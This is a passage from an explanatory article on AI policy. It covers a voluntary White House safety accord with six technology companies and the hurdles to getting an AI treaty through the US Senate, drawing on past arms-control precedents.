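Domestic measures are also mostly voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press described it as a pact to "self-police". No law enforces it, and it gives China nothing to inspect. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Such an office could one day collect the incident reports that Triolo considers necessary, but the law would have to require companies to send them.

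### Getting a treaty through the Senate

The US Senate can approve a treaty only with two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so the Republicans' losses in the November elections are unlikely to matter much for a treaty when the new Congress meets in January 2027. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although its supporters had planned a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

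But two years earlier, a Republican-majority Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, even though it lets foreign inspectors into private American factories. The chemical industry supported the convention, partly because companies in countries that stayed out would have faced trade restrictions. AI companies might accept inspection too if it also applied to their Chinese competitors and kept their code secret.

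A president can also avoid the two-thirds rule. In 1972 Congress approved the first limits on long-range missiles by ordinary majorities in both houses, and many smaller commitments need no vote. Such agreements are easier to make than treaties, but also easier to leave. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it three years later, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.
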